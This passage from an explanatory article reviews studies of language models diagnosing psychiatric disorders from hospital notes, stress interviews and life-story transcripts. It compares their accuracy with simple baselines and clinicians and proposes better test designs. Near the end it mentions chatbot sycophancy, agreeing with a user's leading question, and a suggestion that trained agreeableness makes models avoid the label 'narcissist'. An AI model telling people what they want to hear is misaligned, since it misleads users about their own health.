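| Patients aged 60 or over | 79% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that older patients have longer histories and fuller notes, while young people's symptoms change more. The mix of disorders probably matters too, since most diagnoses of childhood behavioural disorders will be in young people.

Matching a discharge diagnosis is easier than it sounds, because the notes reflect a doctor's judgement even with the diagnosis deleted. A psychiatrist who suspects schizophrenia, for example, asks about voices and writes down the answers. The researchers looked through a sample of notes for phrases that gave away the diagnosis and found no consistent pattern, but this check wouldn't detect a selective choice of facts. They had also excluded 2,896 of the original 12,819 records as incomplete or lacking a clear diagnosis, which left out the patients for whom a doctor would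 most want a second opinion.

Everyone in the study was ill enough to be in hospital, so none of the false positives were healthy people. GPT-4 still diagnosed autism and similar developmental disorders too often. Only 8 patients had one of these rare disorders. GPT-4 identified all 8 when close answers counted, but its PPV was 31%, so it also put about 18 other patients in that group. Most of them had a childhood behavioural disorder such as ADHD.

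### Interviews that never mention symptoms

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a much harder task. Each model read transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about stressful experiences, how they coped and who had supported them. The interviewers didn't ask about psychiatric symptoms. For each transcript, the model answered yes or no to one disorder at a time, and its answers were compared with the person's diagnosis from a separate SCID interview.

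Nearly half of these people had no current disorder, which makes it possible to compare the models with a program that ignores the transcript and always answers "no":

| Accuracy | Always "no" | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 73% | 68% | 72% | 49% | 65% | 62% |
| Depression | 85% | 85% | 86% | 77% | 80% | 78% |
| PTSD | 77% | 79% | 81% | 78% | 65% | 73% |
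| Any current disorder | 48% | 65% | 57% | 62% | 65% | 59% |

No model beat the program on anxiety, and the best result for depression, 86%, beat it by less than one percentage point. The models did identify some cases, however, with Matthews correlations from 0.16 to 0.38, while the program diagnoses nobody and so has a correlation of 0.

These figures also put an upper limit on the models' sensitivity. The highest Matthews correlation in the study was 0.38. If GPT-4.1 Mini reached that with its 86% accuracy, it found about 33 of the 81 people with depression and wrongly flagged about 30 of the other 474, which gives a sensitivity of 41% and a PPV of 52%. If its correlation was lower, it found even fewer. The same calculation for PTSD shows that it also missed more than half of those cases, even allowing for rounding.

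If 100 of 1,000 people have depression, a model with these error rates would correctly flag 41 of them and wrongly flag 57 others. The PHQ-9 would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag 135. The positive predictive values are similar, but the questionnaire, which has the advantage that it includes questions about symptoms, would find about twice as many of the people who are ill.

Other models in the same study made the opposite error. GPT-4o Mini was wrong about anxiety for roughly 283 people. Only 150 people had an anxiety disorder, so even if it missed all of them, it must have wrongly flagged at least 130 others as having one.

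### When people describe coping well

To find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases, Zhu and colleagues analysed the short explanation it gave before each answer. A program counted words for symptoms, impaired functioning, and what the researchers call protective context (coping, support from others, and carrying on as normal). When the model missed an anxiety disorder, its explanation contained more symptom words on average than when it found one (4.2 against 3.5), and more protective words (1.3 against 0.7). The gap in symptom words was larger for PTSD (6.3 against 4.7). The researchers conclude that the model detected the symptoms but gave them less weight because the person seemed to be coping.

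The evidence on symptom words is weaker than it appears. In one example from the paper, the model's output lists low mood, anhedonia and hopelessness as not clearly reported. A simple keyword count would still count these as three symptoms. A missed case with many symptom words may therefore be one in which the output listed many symptoms that were not clearly reported.

The protective words are harder to explain away. The more of them an explanation contained, the likelier the model was to answer "no", for all four questions. But they also went with having no disorder according to the SCID, so the model was right to give them some weight. A diagnosis normally requires distress or impairment, and someone who works, sleeps and sees friends is less likely to qualify. The trouble comes with people who hold down a job while avoiding everything that reminds them of a trauma. (The researchers also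 warn that an explanation is a piece of output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.)

### Differences between groups of people

All five models in the study by Zhu and colleagues judged depression more accurately in men than in women. The gap was 9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini (91% against 82%) and 17 for Llama 3 (89% against 72%). Four of the five were 8 to 15 points less accurate about anxiety disorders in non-white participants than in white participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 71% in both groups. The researchers combined all minorities into one group because there were few minority participants.

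They report no consistent pattern by age, but for PTSD, every model was 14 to 20 points less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for those aged 18 to 44.

These results don't show that the models treat the groups unfairly, because accuracy depends on how common the disorder is in each group. Suppose that 9% of the men and 20% of the women were depressed. The program that always answers "no" would score 91% for men and 80% for women, nearly the same gap as GPT-4.1 Mini's. A fair comparison needs the sensitivity and specificity for each group, and enough people with the disorder in each to measure them. If about 25 of the men were depressed, the sensitivity for men would have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way.

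### Life stories and personality disorders

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study, compared language models with clinicians. Six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists read transcripts in which seven people told their life stories. Three had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Four other experts had already confirmed each patient's diagnosis. Sixteen models and variants processed the same transcripts three times each. Neither the clinicians nor the models received a list of possible diagnoses.

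| | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases recognised | 98% | 67% |
| Borderline diagnoses that were correct | 73% | 100% |
| Narcissistic cases recognised | 3.5% | 33% |

The clinicians named the right diagnosis 51% of the time on average. Twelve of the 16 models scored 57%, the score a model would get by always recognising the borderline patients and the healthy person and always missing the narcissistic patients. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 71%. It recognised one of the three narcissistic patients, and only one other model ever did.

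Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoid the word "narcissist" because developers train them to be agreeable and the word is an insult in everyday speech. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by asking the models about each DSM criterion without naming the disorder. The clinicians also missed two thirds of these cases, so the transcripts may have contained too little evidence.

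The models diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times out of 336, although nobody in the study had it. GPT-4o called patients healthy ten times. Seven people are far too few to rank models against clinicians, even though each transcript was read three times. The clinicians barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14).

The difference in confidence is more informative. Participants rated their certainty on a four-point scale. Clinicians gave the lowest rating, "guessing", to 19% of their diagnoses, and the models gave it to none. Several clinicians wrote that they had too little information, but no model withheld a diagnosis for that reason.

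### Why the errors run in opposite directions

The tests differ in how many healthy people they include and in what the prompt lets a model answer:

| Test | People without a disorder | What the prompt asks for | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook cases (Sarma) | 1 of 106 | All diagnoses, for a patient said to have at least one | Surplus diagnoses |
| *MentalBench* | None | One or more of four disorders | One too many or one too few, depending on the model |
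| Hospital records (Sun and colleagues) | None | The most likely diagnosis | One disorder taken for another |
| Life stories (Drożdż and colleagues) | 1 of 7 | Any diagnosis, or none | Borderline too often, narcissistic too rarely |
| Stress interviews (Zhu and colleagues) | Nearly half | Yes or no to one disorder | Missed cases or false positives, depending on the model |

Prompting a model to list all the diagnoses of a patient described as ill encourages a long list, because extra diagnoses don't lower the model's score unless the testers count the wrong ones. Prompting for only the most likely diagnosis prevents extra diagnoses but guarantees that the model will miss at least one disorder in anyone who has two. On a yes-or-no question about one disorder, a model given little information tends to give a default answer. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4o Mini evidently had different defaults for anxiety.

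Test results also depend on how the case was written. Teaching cases include details such as early waking because they count towards a diagnosis. A model that treats every detail as a symptom will do well on these cases but overdiagnose people in ordinary life, who may wake early just to catch a flight. In the stress interviews, the symptoms needed to decide on a diagnosis often never came up, so the number of cases a model missed partly reflects what was left out of the transcripts.

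Developers can push a language model toward overdiagnosing or toward missing cases by changing the prompt, much as they can move the threshold of a network that produces a score. It is therefore too general to say that language models overdiagnose or that they miss cases. A useful test would fix the prompt in advance, include many people with no disorder and many with two disorders, and allow the answers "no disorder" and "not enough information".

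### Newer models

The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and their successors may well score higher. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (Fong, Carollo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.1 on 46 written cases. Two psychologists rated how close each answer came to the reference diagnosis, and GPT-5.1 did significantly better. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when the prompt told it to act as a clinical psychologist or to estimate how likely each diagnosis was, but the wording made no significant difference to GPT-5.1.

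Better models should make fewer mistakes in applying diagnostic criteria, but they can't recover symptoms that nobody asked about. Written cases may also become less informative as tests, because models already score above 90% on the simplest ones and published cases can end up in the training text of later models.

### People who diagnose themselves

Many people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and ask what is wrong with them. Dolan compares the direct questioning in the first textbook study to what a casual user does, and warns that chatbots may be biased towards finding illness where there is none. A PPV of 40% on teaching cases is weak evidence for this warning, though it may be right, because almost everyone in those cases has a disorder and a psychiatrist chose every detail. Karthik Sarma, who led the study, told Dolan he would expect much worse performance in the real world.

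Somebody worried about ADHD will probably mention lapses of attention but leave out any poor sleep or heavy drinking, because these don't seem relevant. They may also ask "Do I have ADHD?", which suggests the answer. Sarma lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the known problems of these models. But a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, which none of these tests allowed. One that asked about sleep, alcohol and childhood could do better than the same model reading a fixed text.

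It's also easy to ask a chatbot about one disorder after another. Suppose it wrongly answers "yes" for 6% of people without the disorder, about the rate in the calculation for GPT-4.1 Mini and depression. If the errors were independent, a healthy person who asked about ten disorders would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of at least one false positive. The true chance would be lower because real errors will overlap, since tiredness, for example, can suggest several disorders.

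To measure how often self-diagnosis with a chatbot is wrong, researchers could recruit people who have already asked one about their mental health and who agree to share the conversations. An interviewer who hasn't read the conversations would then give everyone a SCID. Researchers could then calculate sensitivity, specificity and PPV for people who actually use chatbots this way. The FDA requires the same measures from makers of autism diagnosis aids. The study would have to include users whom the chatbot had reassured, since a person with bipolar disorder who is told it is only stress may not see a doctor.
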